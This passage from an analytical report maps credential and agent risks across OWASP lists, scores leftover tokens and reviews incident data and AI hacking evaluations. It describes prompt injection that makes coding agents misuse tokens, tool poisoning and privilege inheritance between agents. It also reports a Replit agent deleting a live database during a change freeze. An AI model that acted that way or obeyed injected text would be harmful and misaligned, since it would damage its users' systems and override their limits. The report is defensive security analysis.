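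The Trivy case and the TanStack attack both show that removing old keys and shortening lifetimes isn't enough. But Banerjee goes too far when he calls the goal of a complete inventory obsolete. He also describes credentials for the Internet Archive's support system that sat unused for nearly two years before an attacker exploited them. An inventory that recorded when each credential was last used could have caught those. Two of his proposals, access limited to a purpose and trust that expires by default, are close to OWASP's remedies for NHI5 and NHI7.

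The inventory would be better if it included answers to Banerjee's questions about ownership: why an identity exists right now, who benefits from it, who suffers if someone abuses it, and who can shut it down immediately. A name in the "owner" field may not provide any of these answers, especially if that person has no permission to revoke the credential.

The best argument for the list is that it gives people who find problems and people who fix them a shared vocabulary. Skverer names a common language as one of the list's aims. Resilient Cyber remarks that experienced practitioners will find little new in it, but a vocabulary can be useful without being new. The four scanners that Gao and colleagues compared sometimes used different names for the same risk, and shared categories would make their reports easier to merge. OWASP also publishes its criteria, so a company that disagrees with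 a ranking can identify which assumption doesn't hold for its systems.

People do get the codes wrong. NHI Mgmt Group, which publishes guidance on machine identities, uses "NHI-03" for leftover credentials in one article and for long-lived secrets in another. In OWASP's list, NHI3 means vulnerable third-party identities. Maya's company can avoid this confusion by writing the year and name with the code, as in "NHI1:2025 Improper Offboarding", and noting whether the credential is still needed.

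## Classifying the same finding with lists for agents and tool servers

OWASP's list for machine identities has no code for the bug report that redirected Maya's agent, or for the GitHub log in which nobody can separate her actions from the agent's. Three other OWASP lists help with these problems. They cover agentic applications (ASI01 to ASI10), tool servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP01 to MCP10) and applications built on language models (LLM01 to LLM10). A single leftover token can have codes in all four lists, and the codes suggest different repairs.

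### Identity and privilege abuse in the agentic list

More than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners contributed to the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which OWASP released on 9 December 2025 (OWASP, 2025). Its reviewers came from a wider range of organisations than the five security companies behind the machine identity list. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario) lists reviewers from the US standards institute NIST, the Alan Turing Institute, Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon's cloud business and Zenity, which sells agent security.

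The entry closest to credentials is ASI03, identity and privilege abuse. In *Agentic Security*, Sotiropoulos (2026) describes it as an agent inheriting more authority than it should have. In his example, a coding assistant holds a powerful GitHub token that can change repository settings. When the assistant hands part of a task to a second agent with fewer rights, the token leaks to that agent. An attacker then sends the second agent a crafted request, and the agent uses the token to make a private repository public.

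NHI Mgmt Group's *Complete Guide to the 2026 OWASP Top 10 Risks For Agentic Applications* describes several ways this kind of abuse can happen. The simplest is inherited privilege, where one agent delegates a job to another and passes on all its rights instead of only those the job needs. For example, a manager agent that controls a database might start a worker agent to count last week's orders, and the worker could also delete them.

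Agents may also keep credentials in memory. If an agent stores an SSH key while working for one person and nobody clears its memory, it may still have the key when it works for someone else. An attacker then only has to prompt the agent to use the key. The search through seven kinds of places would miss this copy, so an auditor should also check what each agent stores between sessions.

Another weakness is misplaced trust between agents. An agent may accept a request because it came from inside the company, without checking who originally made it. In one of NHI Mgmt Group's scenarios, a finance agent approves a transfer because of a forged internal message. An attacker can also register a fake agent under a reassuring name such as "Admin Helper". PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03* calls this synthetic identity injection.

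In the last pattern, the system checks a permission some time before the agent uses it. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error. Suppose a workflow checks Maya's access at eleven and runs until evening. If she moves to another team at noon, the agent can continue all afternoon with access she no longer has. A credential issued that morning can therefore become stale in the middle of a task.

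NHI Mgmt Group lists remedies for each of these: permissions that last only as long as the task, separate sessions with memory wiped between them, and an authorisation check at every step. It also describes an "attribution gap", as in Maya's GitHub log, which arises because most agents have no proper identity of their own and borrow someone else's.

Maya's case belongs under ASI02, tool misuse and exploitation, together with ASI01, agent goal hijack, for the injected text. The bug report led her agent to misuse a token she had given it, but the agent gained no new permissions. NHI Mgmt Group would also place this under ASI02, because it treats tool misuse as privilege abuse only when permissions escalate. It lists tools with far more permissions than they need among the common causes of ASI02. ASI03 is easy to apply too broadly. It fits better when someone acts with authority that nobody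 meant to give them, for example by using a stolen key.

### Outside components in the agentic list

ASI04, agentic supply chain vulnerabilities, covers the outside components that an agent trusts. Agents load many of these at runtime, so a tool that passed a security check last week may behave differently today. NHI Mgmt Group's examples include compromised MCP servers and registries, tools whose names imitate a legitimate product, and tool descriptions with hidden instructions. In one case, a malicious MCP server posed as the email service Postmark and secretly forwarded emails.

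The recommended defences are signatures, lists of approved tools, sandboxes and continuous monitoring. These help a company decide whether to trust a component, but they don't withdraw credentials. Maya's company could check every tool it uses and still leave the former bug tracker supplier with a working token.

Even the leaders of the project apply ASI04 loosely. Sotiropoulos and colleagues use the "GitHub MCP exploit" as their example, apparently meaning Invariant Labs' demonstration, in which GitHub's server worked properly and only the text it delivered was malicious. If ASI04 covered a tool's output, almost every injection that arrives through a tool would count as a supply chain attack, and the category would no longer help anyone find a compromised supplier. One could still argue that a tool's output is part of the supply chain, and Sotiropoulos's slides include a scenario of that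 kind.

### The list for MCP servers

OWASP has not finished its list for MCP servers. The entry codes carry the year 2025, but in late November 2026 the project page still showed the list in the third of five phases, beta release and pilot testing. The names and numbers could change before the final release. Five of the ten entries concern credentials or the suppliers that hold them. The examples here are invented.

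| Code | Name | Fault | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP01 | Token mismanagement and secret exposure | Hard-coded credentials, long-lived tokens, or secrets in model memory and logs | A GitHub token in an agent's settings file |
| MCP02 | Privilege escalation via scope creep | Temporary or loosely defined permissions expand over time | A server got write access for one release and still has it |
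| MCP04 | Software supply chain attacks and dependency tampering | A compromised dependency changes the agent's behaviour or opens a backdoor | A server's update includes a library that an attacker controls |
| MCP07 | Insufficient authentication and authorization | Servers, tools or agents fail to verify identities or enforce access rules | The team's chat server uses the administrator's token for every caller |
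| MCP09 | Shadow MCP servers | Staff run servers without the company's approval or supervision | A developer sets up a server for a database trial and tells nobody |

MCP01 combines faults that need different repairs. The machine identity list separates a leaked secret (NHI2) from a long-lived one (NHI7), but MCP01 can cover both. A token that a server prints in its debugging log needs replacing at once, while a token that is merely two years old can wait until the company has a replacement ready. Auditors who use MCP01 should also note which fault they found.

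MCP02 is more precise than the general category for excess scope because it describes permissions that grow, even if the access was right at first. Scopes accumulate under the MCP rules, so a server that an agent uses for many different tasks can gradually collect a very broad token. An inventory that records only the current scope won't show this growth, so the company should keep earlier entries to compare, for example, March's scope with September's.

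MCP07 is the natural code for the servers that Huang and colleagues classed as insecure. MCP09 concerns how servers are set up. OWASP observes that developers, researchers and data scientists often start such servers for an experiment, with default credentials or an unprotected interface. Nobody outside the experiment knows the server exists, so nobody is likely to remove its credentials when the experiment ends.

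### The list for language model applications

In August 2026, OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its oldest AI list, the Top 10 for applications built on large language models. Prompt injection stayed first, excessive agency rose from sixth to third, and supply chain fell from third to fourth. The code LLM03 therefore refers to supply chain in the 2025 edition and excessive agency in the 2026 edition, so someone reading a finding labelled "LLM03" without a year could investigate the wrong problem.

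Superblocks' *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* defines excessive agency as too much permission, functionality or autonomy, which lets a system take consequential actions with too little oversight. Only permission is about credentials. An agent with a narrow token may still have too much autonomy if it can publish a release without asking anyone. The supply chain category (LLM04:2026) covers weaknesses in models, training data, plugins and dependencies that carry over into systems built on them.

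Superblocks also wrongly calls the rise of excessive agency the biggest move on the list. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists unbounded consumption sixth, up from tenth, and improper output handling tenth, down from fifth.

The new ranking has more evidence behind it than the earlier ones because OWASP tested its experts' judgment against thousands of real incidents. Michael Bargury, Zenity's chief technology officer, says that the experts' judgment matched the incident record most clearly on excessive agency. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, concludes that security teams should assume an AI will sometimes be fooled and should put enforceable limits on what it can access.

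### An academic alternative

*Who Governs the Machine?*, the academic taxonomy from April 2026, has two parts. The first catalogues 37 risks in eight domains. The second, the Machine Identity Governance Taxonomy, sets out six domains an organisation should manage: an identity's lifecycle, how it is authenticated, what it may access, who is accountable for its actions, the integrity of its supply chain, and compliance with the laws of different countries.

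The taxonomy's first domain, governance, helps explain why a fault occurred. An auditor who finds a leftover token can label it NHI1 and delete it, but might also ask who was responsible for removing it and why that person didn't know. The taxonomy's discussion of agents adds that several permissions can each be reasonable and still add up to more than anyone approved, which is easy to miss when checking tokens one at a time. For example, an agent allowed to read customer records and send email can send the whole customer list to a stranger.

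Kurtz and Krawiecka expect narrow frameworks for agents to go out of date before companies adopt them, so they chose domains for their taxonomy that should last longer. LLM03 changed meaning after a single edition, which gives them some support. But their scope is very wide. They attribute the 2024 CrowdStrike outage to "a single ungoverned automated agent", although a faulty software update caused it. For someone working through a spreadsheet of tokens, the OWASP codes are more practical because scanners and colleagues are more likely to use them.

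### One token in every list

In January, Karim, a developer at Maya's company, connected the team's agents to a code search server run by an outside supplier and pasted a GitHub token into the server's configuration. The token had no expiry date and could write to all forty repositories, although the server only needed to read one. Karim left in May, and the company closed his account, but the token kept working because he had created it under a service account. The team stopped needing the search server when he left, but it remained in the agents' settings. In September, an attacker took over the server.

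| Fault | Machine identities (2025) | Agentic (2026) | MCP (2025, beta) | LLM (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody removed the token when the need ended | NHI1 | None | None | None |
| The token has no expiry date | NHI7 | None | MCP01 | None |
| The token covers forty repositories instead of one | NHI5 | ASI02 or ASI03 | MCP02 | LLM03 |
| An attacker takes over the supplier's server | NHI3 | ASI04 | MCP04 | LLM04 |
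| The attacker copies the token and uses it | NHI2 | ASI03 | MCP01 | None |
| The server sends text that redirects the agents | None | ASI01 | MCP03 | LLM01 |

The machine identity list covers the token's lifecycle best and is the only one of the four with a code for a token that nobody needs any more. MCP01 comes closest among the others, but it covers long-lived tokens whether or not anyone needs them. ASI03 applies once somebody abuses the token, when it is too late for the company to remove it quietly. The nearest risk in the academic catalogue is Static Credential Persistence.

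To classify the agents' behaviour, the company needs the agentic list or the language model list. Their codes for goal hijack (ASI01) and prompt injection (LLM01) describe how text from the compromised server could redirect an agent that still connects to it. MCP03, tool poisoning, covers the same event from the server's side. These codes don't apply if the attacker copies the token and uses it from another machine, because no agent takes part.

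All four lists have a code for the compromised supplier. ASI04 is probably the most helpful because it names MCP servers and registries, but NHI3 draws attention to the access that the supplier holds. MCP09 also applies if Karim connected the server without approval, as does MCP07 if the server answers anyone who calls it.

If the security team files the case under only one label, it could fix only part of the problem. Under ASI04 alone, it may remove the search server from every agent's settings while the attacker continues to use the copied token. Under NHI1 alone, it may delete the token while the agents still read text from a server the attacker controls.

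OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) links 51 vulnerabilities from four source lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including the EU AI Act and those from NIST and ISO. It can help a compliance officer show which legal or industry requirement a control meets, but somebody still has to decide which vulnerabilities Karim's token represents.

### What happens when researchers code hundreds of incidents

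Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) applied the agentic list on a much larger scale in *The Agent Incident Registry*. They searched 17 kinds of sources, such as security advisories, court records and press reports, and found 602 candidate incidents disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. After merging duplicates, they had 487 records, each with a source and a supporting quotation.

The registry separates realised harm, in which a real party suffered a consequence, from demonstrated harm, in which somebody showed that an attack was possible. For example, a coding agent on the development platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, which counts as realised harm. Researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. The title of a paper about that attack calls it a "real-world" exploit, but Kumar and colleagues count it as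 demonstrated because nobody documented harm to a customer.

| How the incident became public | Records | Realised | Demonstrated only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt observed in the wild | 110 | 92 | 18 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 | 5 |
| Responsible disclosure of a weakness | 199 | 2 | 197 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 83 |
| Total | 487 | 184 | 303 |

The 38% share of realised harm is a poor measure of how dangerous agents are, because it depends on how many demonstrations researchers published. Kumar and colleagues tested this on the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself took the action. Of these, 81 (24%) involved realised harm. Removing 75 records from a single research website, none of which involved realised harm, raised the share to 31%.

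There was no attacker in 34 of those 81 cases. An agent with too much access can delete a database by mistake, so limiting its token's permissions also protects against errors. The agentic list fits these cases poorly because ASI01, ASI03 and ASI04 mostly describe attacks. Sotiropoulos uses the Replit incident as his example of ASI10, rogue agents, but an auditor who labels it that way should also record that the agent had the access to delete a live database.

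The researchers judged 451 of the 487 records to be in scope for the agentic list. Most of the other 36 involved perception or planning errors by machines without generative AI. The 451 records received 964 codes, an average of 2.14 each, and 350 records received more than one code.

One curator chose some of those codes when labelling many of the records earlier. The team then wrote rules that add a code when a record contains the required evidence. For ASI03, the record must show abuse of credentials, identity, authorisation, delegation or inherited privileges. For ASI04, it must show that a component such as a package, plugin or MCP server was hostile, compromised or tampered with. In the end, 271 records kept at least one of the curator's codes, 175 had codes from the rules alone, and the team overrode the rules for five.

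A second person checked every record and its labels, but could see the first person's choices. This would have caught obvious mistakes, but it doesn't show whether two people working separately would choose the same codes. The leaders of the agentic list chose the GitHub MCP demonstration as their example of ASI04, yet it doesn't seem to qualify under the registry's rule. That suggests people working separately could disagree substantially.

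Kumar and colleagues say their counts do not rank the risks. The categories overlap, and the rules derive some codes from other labels in the same record. The registry also covers only incidents that somebody disclosed and the researchers found, and it does not record how many agents ran without trouble. Each campaign counts once, so a worm that infects hundreds of packages counts the same as one stolen key.

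Their employer sells agent security products, and they disclose that this conflict of interest could have affected what they collected and how they coded it. To their credit, they refused to publish a ranking of agent risks, which would have made good marketing material. The same caution applies to OWASP's use of incidents in its new ranking of language model risks. Thousands of incidents are a useful check on expert opinion, but any collection of public reports over-represents what researchers and journalists like to publish.

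The registry has a more serious gap for anyone interested in credentials. Its field for the access that an agent's tools had is "unknown" in all 487 records, so the registry can't show how many incidents involved an overprivileged token. This gap and the missing dates in the five cases above make public reports a poor source of evidence on both excess scope and staleness.

### Whether the overlap is a defect

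An average of more than two codes per incident could mean that the categories are badly defined, or that most incidents have more than one cause. Karim's token supports the second explanation. Someone could give it an expiry date without narrowing its scope, or narrow its scope without removing it from the supplier's server. Codes that lead to separate repairs describe separate faults, and if the auditor had to choose only one, the others would be hidden. The registry's average is weaker evidence because the rules added codes to those the curator had already chosen, which raised it.

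ASI04, MCP04 and LLM04 come from different lists but all describe the takeover of Karim's search server, so using all three adds no information. Such overlap exists mostly because separate OWASP projects wrote the lists. It does little harm as long as nobody counts the three codes as separate problems.

The boundary between ASI02 and ASI03 looks like a defect. To choose between them, an auditor has to know whether the agent exceeded its intended permissions. The company can check this for its own agents if its inventory records each token's purpose and scope. An outsider reading a public report usually can't, so two careful people could classify the same incident differently. Astrix's *The OWASP Agentic Top 10 Just Dropped* avoids the difficulty by treating ASI02, ASI03 and ASI04 together as matters of identities, tools and delegated trust. That is reasonable as a description, but Astrix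 sells identity security, and such a broad grouping makes more incidents look like identity problems.

Maya's company can avoid most of this trouble by recording each fault on one line, in plain words, and adding the codes afterward. It should then count tokens and faults instead of codes. The table for Karim's token contains sixteen different codes, and a dashboard that added them up would show sixteen problems when the company has one token to revoke and one server to disconnect.

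## Deciding which credentials to fix first

Maya's company now has a list of tokens and their faults, and its security team can't repair all of them in one day, so it has to rank the individual tokens. Working down the OWASP list, starting with everything labelled NHI1, wouldn't do this because OWASP ranked kinds of weakness across many organisations.

### Why a category's rank is not a key's priority

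Once the company has found a faulty key, OWASP's ratings for how common the weakness is (prevalence) and how easy it is to find (detectability) no longer matter.

OWASP's ratings, as Skverer describes them, assume a capable attacker and the worst outcome, so the company has to estimate exploitability and impact again. The rankings also don't account for local protections. A key that a service accepts only from the company's own network is much less useful to someone who steals it, but its category keeps the same rank.

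Expert rankings can also change with the method used to collect them. OWASP publishes a separate list of ten agent risks, supposedly in descending order of severity, with tool misuse first, access control violations second and cascading failures third. In a December 2025 survey reported in the same document, contributors put access control violations first, tool misuse in the upper middle and cascading failures near the bottom. The average scores for all ten risks fell within 31% of the possible range, so small differences of opinion could reorder much of the list.

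### Scoring an agent's flaws with AIVSS

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) comes closer to what the company needs, because it scores a particular flaw in a particular agent. Sotiropoulos and colleagues mention it as a companion to the agentic list. Huang (2026) announced the current version, 0.8, on 19 March in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. The security vendor Spektion describes AIVSS as early-stage.

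The calculation starts from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual scale for the technical severity of software flaws. AIVSS requires CVSS version 4.0, which scores damage to the flawed system separately from damage to other systems connected to it. The assessor then adds three more inputs:

| Input | Values |
|---|---|
| Base score, *B* | CVSS 4.0 score, from 0 to 10 |
| Factor sum, *F* | Ten features of the agent, each worth 0, 0.5 or 1 |
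| Threat multiplier, *T* | 1.00 if attackers already use the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists, 0.50 if nobody knows of an exploit |
| Mitigation factor, *M* | 1.00 for weak or no protection, 0.83 for partial protection, 0.67 for strong protection |

The ten features are autonomy, access to tools, control through natural language, use of context, unpredictability, opacity, memory, changing identity, work with other agents and self-modification. The formula is:

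AIVSS = [*B* + (10 − *B*) × *F*/10 × *T*] × *M*

The agent's features fill part of the gap between the base score and 10. In one of OWASP's examples, an agent reuses administrator credentials from an earlier session. The base score is 8.7, which leaves a gap of 1.3. The features add up to 8, the attack has been demonstrated, and there is no protection against it. The features therefore add 1.3 × 0.8 × 0.97, or about 1.0, for a final score of 9.7. Scores of 9.0 or higher count as Critical.

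Two of the ten features directly concern credentials. For tools, an agent scores 0 if it can only read, 0.5 if it can write within tight limits, and 1 if it has broad authority over something like a cloud account or build system. For identity, it scores 0 if it uses a fixed service account and 1 if it can take on different roles as it runs. An agent with one permanent, overprivileged service account therefore gets an identity score of 0. That makes sense for a measure of whether an agent can switch roles, but it could mislead someone into thinking the account is safe. The tools score and the base score have to reflect the excess permissions instead.

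The features make little difference when the base score is high. Giving the agent in OWASP's example a fixed identity would lower its score only from 9.7 to 9.6. Each full feature adds about 0.13 to a base score of 8.7, but 0.77 to a base score of 2.1. AIVSS is therefore most informative about flaws that look minor until someone considers what the agent can do. For those, OWASP sensibly recommends restricting the agent instead of concentrating on the underlying flaw.

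The mitigation factor has a much larger effect. Partial protection limits any score to 8.3, so no partially protected flaw can be Critical. Strong protection limits any score to 6.7, which is Medium. Strong protection would reduce the administrator example to 6.5, well below the base score of 8.7 that OWASP describes as a floor.

OWASP calls the 0.67 provisional and hopes to calibrate it with data from companies. Public incident records won't help much, because too few sources reported how safeguards performed for Kumar and colleagues to include this in their statistics. Their registry shows realised harm in 54% of records about fully autonomous systems and 8% of those about systems that need a person's approval. This gap may support counting autonomy as a risk, but it may instead reflect which events people reported, since the approval group contained only two records of real attacks or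 accidents, compared with 33 in the autonomous group.

AIVSS also doesn't separate serious findings well. OWASP advises treating all scores in the same band as equal. Of its ten examples, seven are Critical and three are High, but only three would be Critical on base scores alone. A company with those ten findings would still have to decide which of the seven Critical ones to fix first. OWASP is working on a companion method that uses decision trees, which may help.

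AIVSS is useful for comparing agents, but a company needs something simpler for comparing leftover credentials. The main difficulty is that the ten AIVSS features describe an agent, and a thief can use a copied token without one. No agent uses the refresh token that a former supplier holds, for example, so the features would add nothing to its score. The base score is also hard to apply, because CVSS was designed for software flaws and a leftover token usually has no published score.

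### Six questions for each credential

The company can answer these questions from its inventory:

1. Does the credential still work? If not, the company can close the entry.
2. Is it exposed to anyone who shouldn't have it?
3. What can it reach?
4. Does the agent that uses it read untrusted text?
5. Does anyone need it?
6. How hard is it to remove or replace?

Questions two to four measure danger, and the company can give each answer a number:

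| Points | Exposure | Reach | Untrusted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only the program that needs it can read it | Not used | No agent uses it |
| 1 | Other programs on a company machine can read it | Reads data of little value | The agent reads only text that staff wrote |
| 2 | A supplier or former employee may have a copy | Reads sensitive data or changes one minor system | The agent reads strangers' text, but a person approves each change |
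| 3 | Strangers can read it, or a thief has it | Changes live systems, many repositories or software that others install | The agent reads strangers' text and acts alone |

The danger score is:

danger = reach × (exposure + untrusted text)

An attacker can gain the same access by stealing an exposed credential or by using untrusted text to trick the agent that holds it, so the formula adds the scores for exposure and untrusted text. It multiplies the sum by reach because reach determines how much damage either route can do. Other scales and formulas would also be reasonable, so the order needs testing with different weights.

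A credential can reach further than its listed permissions. Koch (2026), in *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense*, argues that companies should consider how easily an attacker can combine a weakness with others. His example is Copy Fail, a 2026 flaw in the Linux kernel that gave an ordinary user full control of a machine. An attacker could not use it alone to break in remotely, but a stolen login or a malicious build job would provide the access needed to exploit it. A key that only starts jobs on a build machine may therefore deserve three points for reach if that machine also holds publishing tokens.

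The last two questions help the company choose a repair and schedule it, but they don't belong in the danger score. Suppose the company also scored each credential from zero to three on how unneeded it is and how easy it is to remove, then added up all five scores. An old test key might get 1 + 1 + 0 + 3 + 3 = 8, and a publishing token that anyone can copy might get 3 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 2 = 8, even though only the token is an emergency.

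Whatever its score, a working credential that strangers can read and that opens anything valuable should be the first one the company deals with, because attackers may try it within minutes. Koch similarly argues that, for software flaws, exposure and known exploitation should count for more than a general severity score.

### Six credentials with scores

The following six credentials are invented, and all of them still work.

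| Credential | Situation | Exposure | Reach | Text | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing token | In a public repository, and a build job uses it for every release | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 × (3 + 0) = 9 |
| Departed developer's token | Can change every repository in the organisation, and she may have kept a copy | 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 × (2 + 0) = 6 |
| Former supplier's refresh token | Gives access to bug reports, including unfixed security flaws | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 × (2 + 0) = 4 |
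| Old test key | Reads sample data, and sits in a laptop's shell profile | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 × (1 + 0) = 1 |
| Coding agent's token | Can change every repository, and the agent reads strangers' bug reports and acts alone | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 |
| One-hour production token | A deployment job gets a new one for each run and uses it to change the live shop | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 × (1 + 0) = 3 |

The coding agent's token gets the highest score even though it is in daily use and has not leaked, so a search for stale or leaked credentials would miss it. The publishing token still comes first because of the override rule.

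The answers to the last two questions turn the scores into a plan:

| Order | Credential | Danger | Needed? | Time | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Publishing token | 9 | Yes | 1 hour | Replace it and update the build job |
| 2 | Former supplier's refresh token | 4 | No | 15 minutes | Withdraw the supplier's access |
| 3 | Old test key | 1 | No | 15 minutes | Delete it |
| 4 | Coding agent's token | 12 | Yes | 4 hours | Limit it to the repositories the agent works on |
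| 5 | Departed developer's token | 6 | Unknown | 6 hours | Find out what uses it, then remove or replace it |
| 6 | One-hour production token | 3 | Yes | 1 week | Keep it for now and narrow its scope later |

The supplier's token and the test key come before the more dangerous agent token because removing both delays the work on the agent by only half an hour. If the company had a hundred test keys, deleting them at 15 minutes each would take 25 hours, so it should fix the agent first.

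The one-hour token is at the bottom partly because the next deployment would create another one if the company revoked it. The company has to change what the deployment job may request instead, which takes longer than deleting a key.

### Whether the order survives different weights

A security team could reasonably disagree with the formula, for example because it considers theft more likely than prompt injection or cares more about the worst possible damage. The table shows the scores under four other assumptions.

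| Credential | Equal weights | Exposure counts double | Text counts double | Text ignored | Reach squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent's token | 12 | 15 | 21 | 3 | 36 |
| Publishing token | 9 | 18 | 9 | 9 | 27 |
| Departed developer's token | 6 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Former supplier's refresh token | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| One-hour production token | 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Old test key | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

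The test key ranks last in every column. The publishing token always ranks above the departed developer's token, which always ranks above the supplier's. Only the agent's token changes rank much, from first to joint fourth.

If *e* is the weight on exposure and *t* the weight on untrusted text, the agent's token scores 3*e* + 9*t* and the publishing token scores 9*e*. The agent's token outscores the publishing token when *t* is more than two thirds of *e*, the departed developer's token when *t* is more than one third of *e*, and the supplier's token when *t* is more than one ninth of *e*. If prompt injection, the risk from untrusted text, gets only half the weight of exposure, the agent's token still ranks second.

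No one can check the figure of two thirds against incident data, because public records leave out the agents that run without trouble. But the demonstrations described earlier show that the attack works, so ignoring untrusted text altogether would be hard to defend.

Errors in the scores can matter more than the weights. If a person approves each of the coding agent's changes, its danger score falls from 12 to 9, the same as the publishing token's. If the supplier's approval also covers changes to live systems, its token's score rises from 4 to 6. If the deployment machine runs only the deployment job, the production token scores 0 and falls below the test key. Time is probably better spent checking what a token can do than debating the formula.

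The scores share a weakness with AIVSS in that they show only rank order. A credential that scores 12 isn't necessarily twice as risky as one that scores 6, so the company shouldn't average the scores or present their total to managers as a measure of its security.

### Three orders of work

Many teams use a simpler rule than a score, which is to finish fixing one kind of problem before moving to the next. The three obvious starting points are offboarding, leaks and the scope of active agents.

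OWASP's ranking for machine identities puts offboarding first. Deleting an unneeded credential removes its risk completely, and nobody has to build a replacement. People also seldom watch unused accounts, so misuse could continue for a long time. But most of the credentials with a known status in the five cases above were in normal use, so a team could delete hundreds of old keys and leave its most dangerous agent untouched.

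Incident responders start with leaked credentials that still work, because strangers may already have them. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that AI models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, in most cases using basic methods, including reusing exposed credentials. But fixing only leaked credentials does not reduce the damage the next leak can do.

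The agentic list supports narrowing active agents' permissions, since several of its entries concern misuse of access that an agent legitimately holds. In OWASP's survey, contributors ranked access control violations as the most severe agent risk. Narrower tokens also limit accidents by agents in daily use, which deleting old keys can't do. The drawback is that someone has to work out which permissions an agent needs, and the agent's tasks may fail if that person guesses wrong.

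To compare the choices in the example, suppose one person does all the repairs, starting with the chosen group and taking the rest in order of danger. Multiplying each credential's danger score by the hours until its repair is finished, then adding the results, gives a total in point-hours, where lower is better. This treats the danger scores as real quantities, so only large differences between totals are meaningful. The totals leave out the one-hour token because it would come last whichever group was chosen.

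| Order of work | Sequence | Point-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Offboarding first | Developer, supplier, test key, agent, publishing | 297 |
| Active agents first | Agent, publishing, developer, supplier, test key | 216 |
| Leaks first | Publishing, agent, developer, supplier, test key | 192 |
| Leak, then quick removals, then the rest | Publishing, supplier, test key, agent, developer | 151 |

Starting with offboarding does badly here because the company needs six hours to find out what uses the departed developer's token, and the leaked publishing token stays public all that time. If the company could safely remove the developer's token in 15 minutes, offboarding first would total 113 point-hours, compared with 128 for leaks first and 152 for agents first. The case for starting with offboarding therefore depends on good records of what each credential is for.

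Even at 113 point-hours, that order leaves the publishing token publicly exposed for almost six hours. Point-hours understate the danger because they weight every hour equally, while the first few minutes after a leak may be the most dangerous.

Karim's token, from the previous section, would be at or near the front of the queue under all three approaches, because it was unneeded, in an attacker's hands and valid for forty repositories that active agents worked on. Under all three, a credential that no longer works can wait, and a one-hour token with a narrow scope needs little attention. The approaches differ mostly on credentials with a single serious fault.

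Koch's roadmap for companies also starts with identity, though its first month mainly covers protecting administrators and remote logins. He links governing machine identities to threats expected in 6 to 18 months. That timing is reasonable for a company with no agents, but Maya's company already has several that can change its code.

### Whether the 2025 exploitability ratings still hold

OWASP rated exploitability before AI models could break into a well-designed network by themselves. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports a test of whether a model could find and use a route through Zero Energy, a simulated company network, without help. The network's designers had modelled the likely threats, reviewed its security and planted no way in.

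GPT-6.2 Astra hacked a simulated network in all 12 runs, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. An earlier, easier test gives some idea of how quickly models are improving. In that test, by the AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on another simulated network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

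The conditions favoured the attacker because the institute switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The Zero Energy test also doesn't measure how often a leftover credential provides the way in. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the earlier GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges on real software and hardware and 39% of the hard ones, but none of the "elite" ones.

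Criminals may soon have similar abilities. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February 2026 the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of hacking task a model can complete reliably was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its estimate of eight months three months earlier. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the maker's safeguards, were four to five months behind the best closed ones on a set of 70 tasks, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. The institute cautions that this gap doesn't predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps.

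Real attacks already use weaker models. On 24 November, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The NCSC attributed much of the rise to freely available hacking frameworks combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. None of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new. The agency's chief executive had made a similar point three weeks earlier, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). He expected trouble because attackers can now find long-tolerated weaknesses at great scale, not because AI has made new kinds of attack possible.

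OWASP gave improper offboarding the highest exploitability score in 2025, so that rating can't get any worse. But OWASP assumed an attacker with the necessary skill and information, and cheap AI agents give both to many more attackers. The ratings OWASP set at "average" or "hard" because the attack required expertise are therefore the most likely to be out of date. If those ratings rise, the categories will move closer together and their order will mean even less.

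AIVSS already allows for some of this. With its default threat multiplier of 0.97, it scores a published demonstration almost as high as an active attack, partly because OWASP expects AI to turn demonstrations into attacks quickly. In the administrator example, the score rises only from 9.2 with no known exploit to 9.7 with active attacks, so the flaw is Critical either way.

In the six-credential example, the change mainly affects credentials stored inside the company. One point for exposure made sense when an intruder needed time and skill to search a machine and work out what each key opened, but two may be fairer if software can do that with little effort. The coding agent's token then rises from 12 to 15, the one-hour production token from 3 to 6 and the test key from 1 to 2. The production token moves from fifth place to a tie for third with the departed developer's token, and the rest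 of the order stays the same. The production token's short lifetime offers little protection against an intruder already on the deployment machine, because each new run supplies a fresh token.

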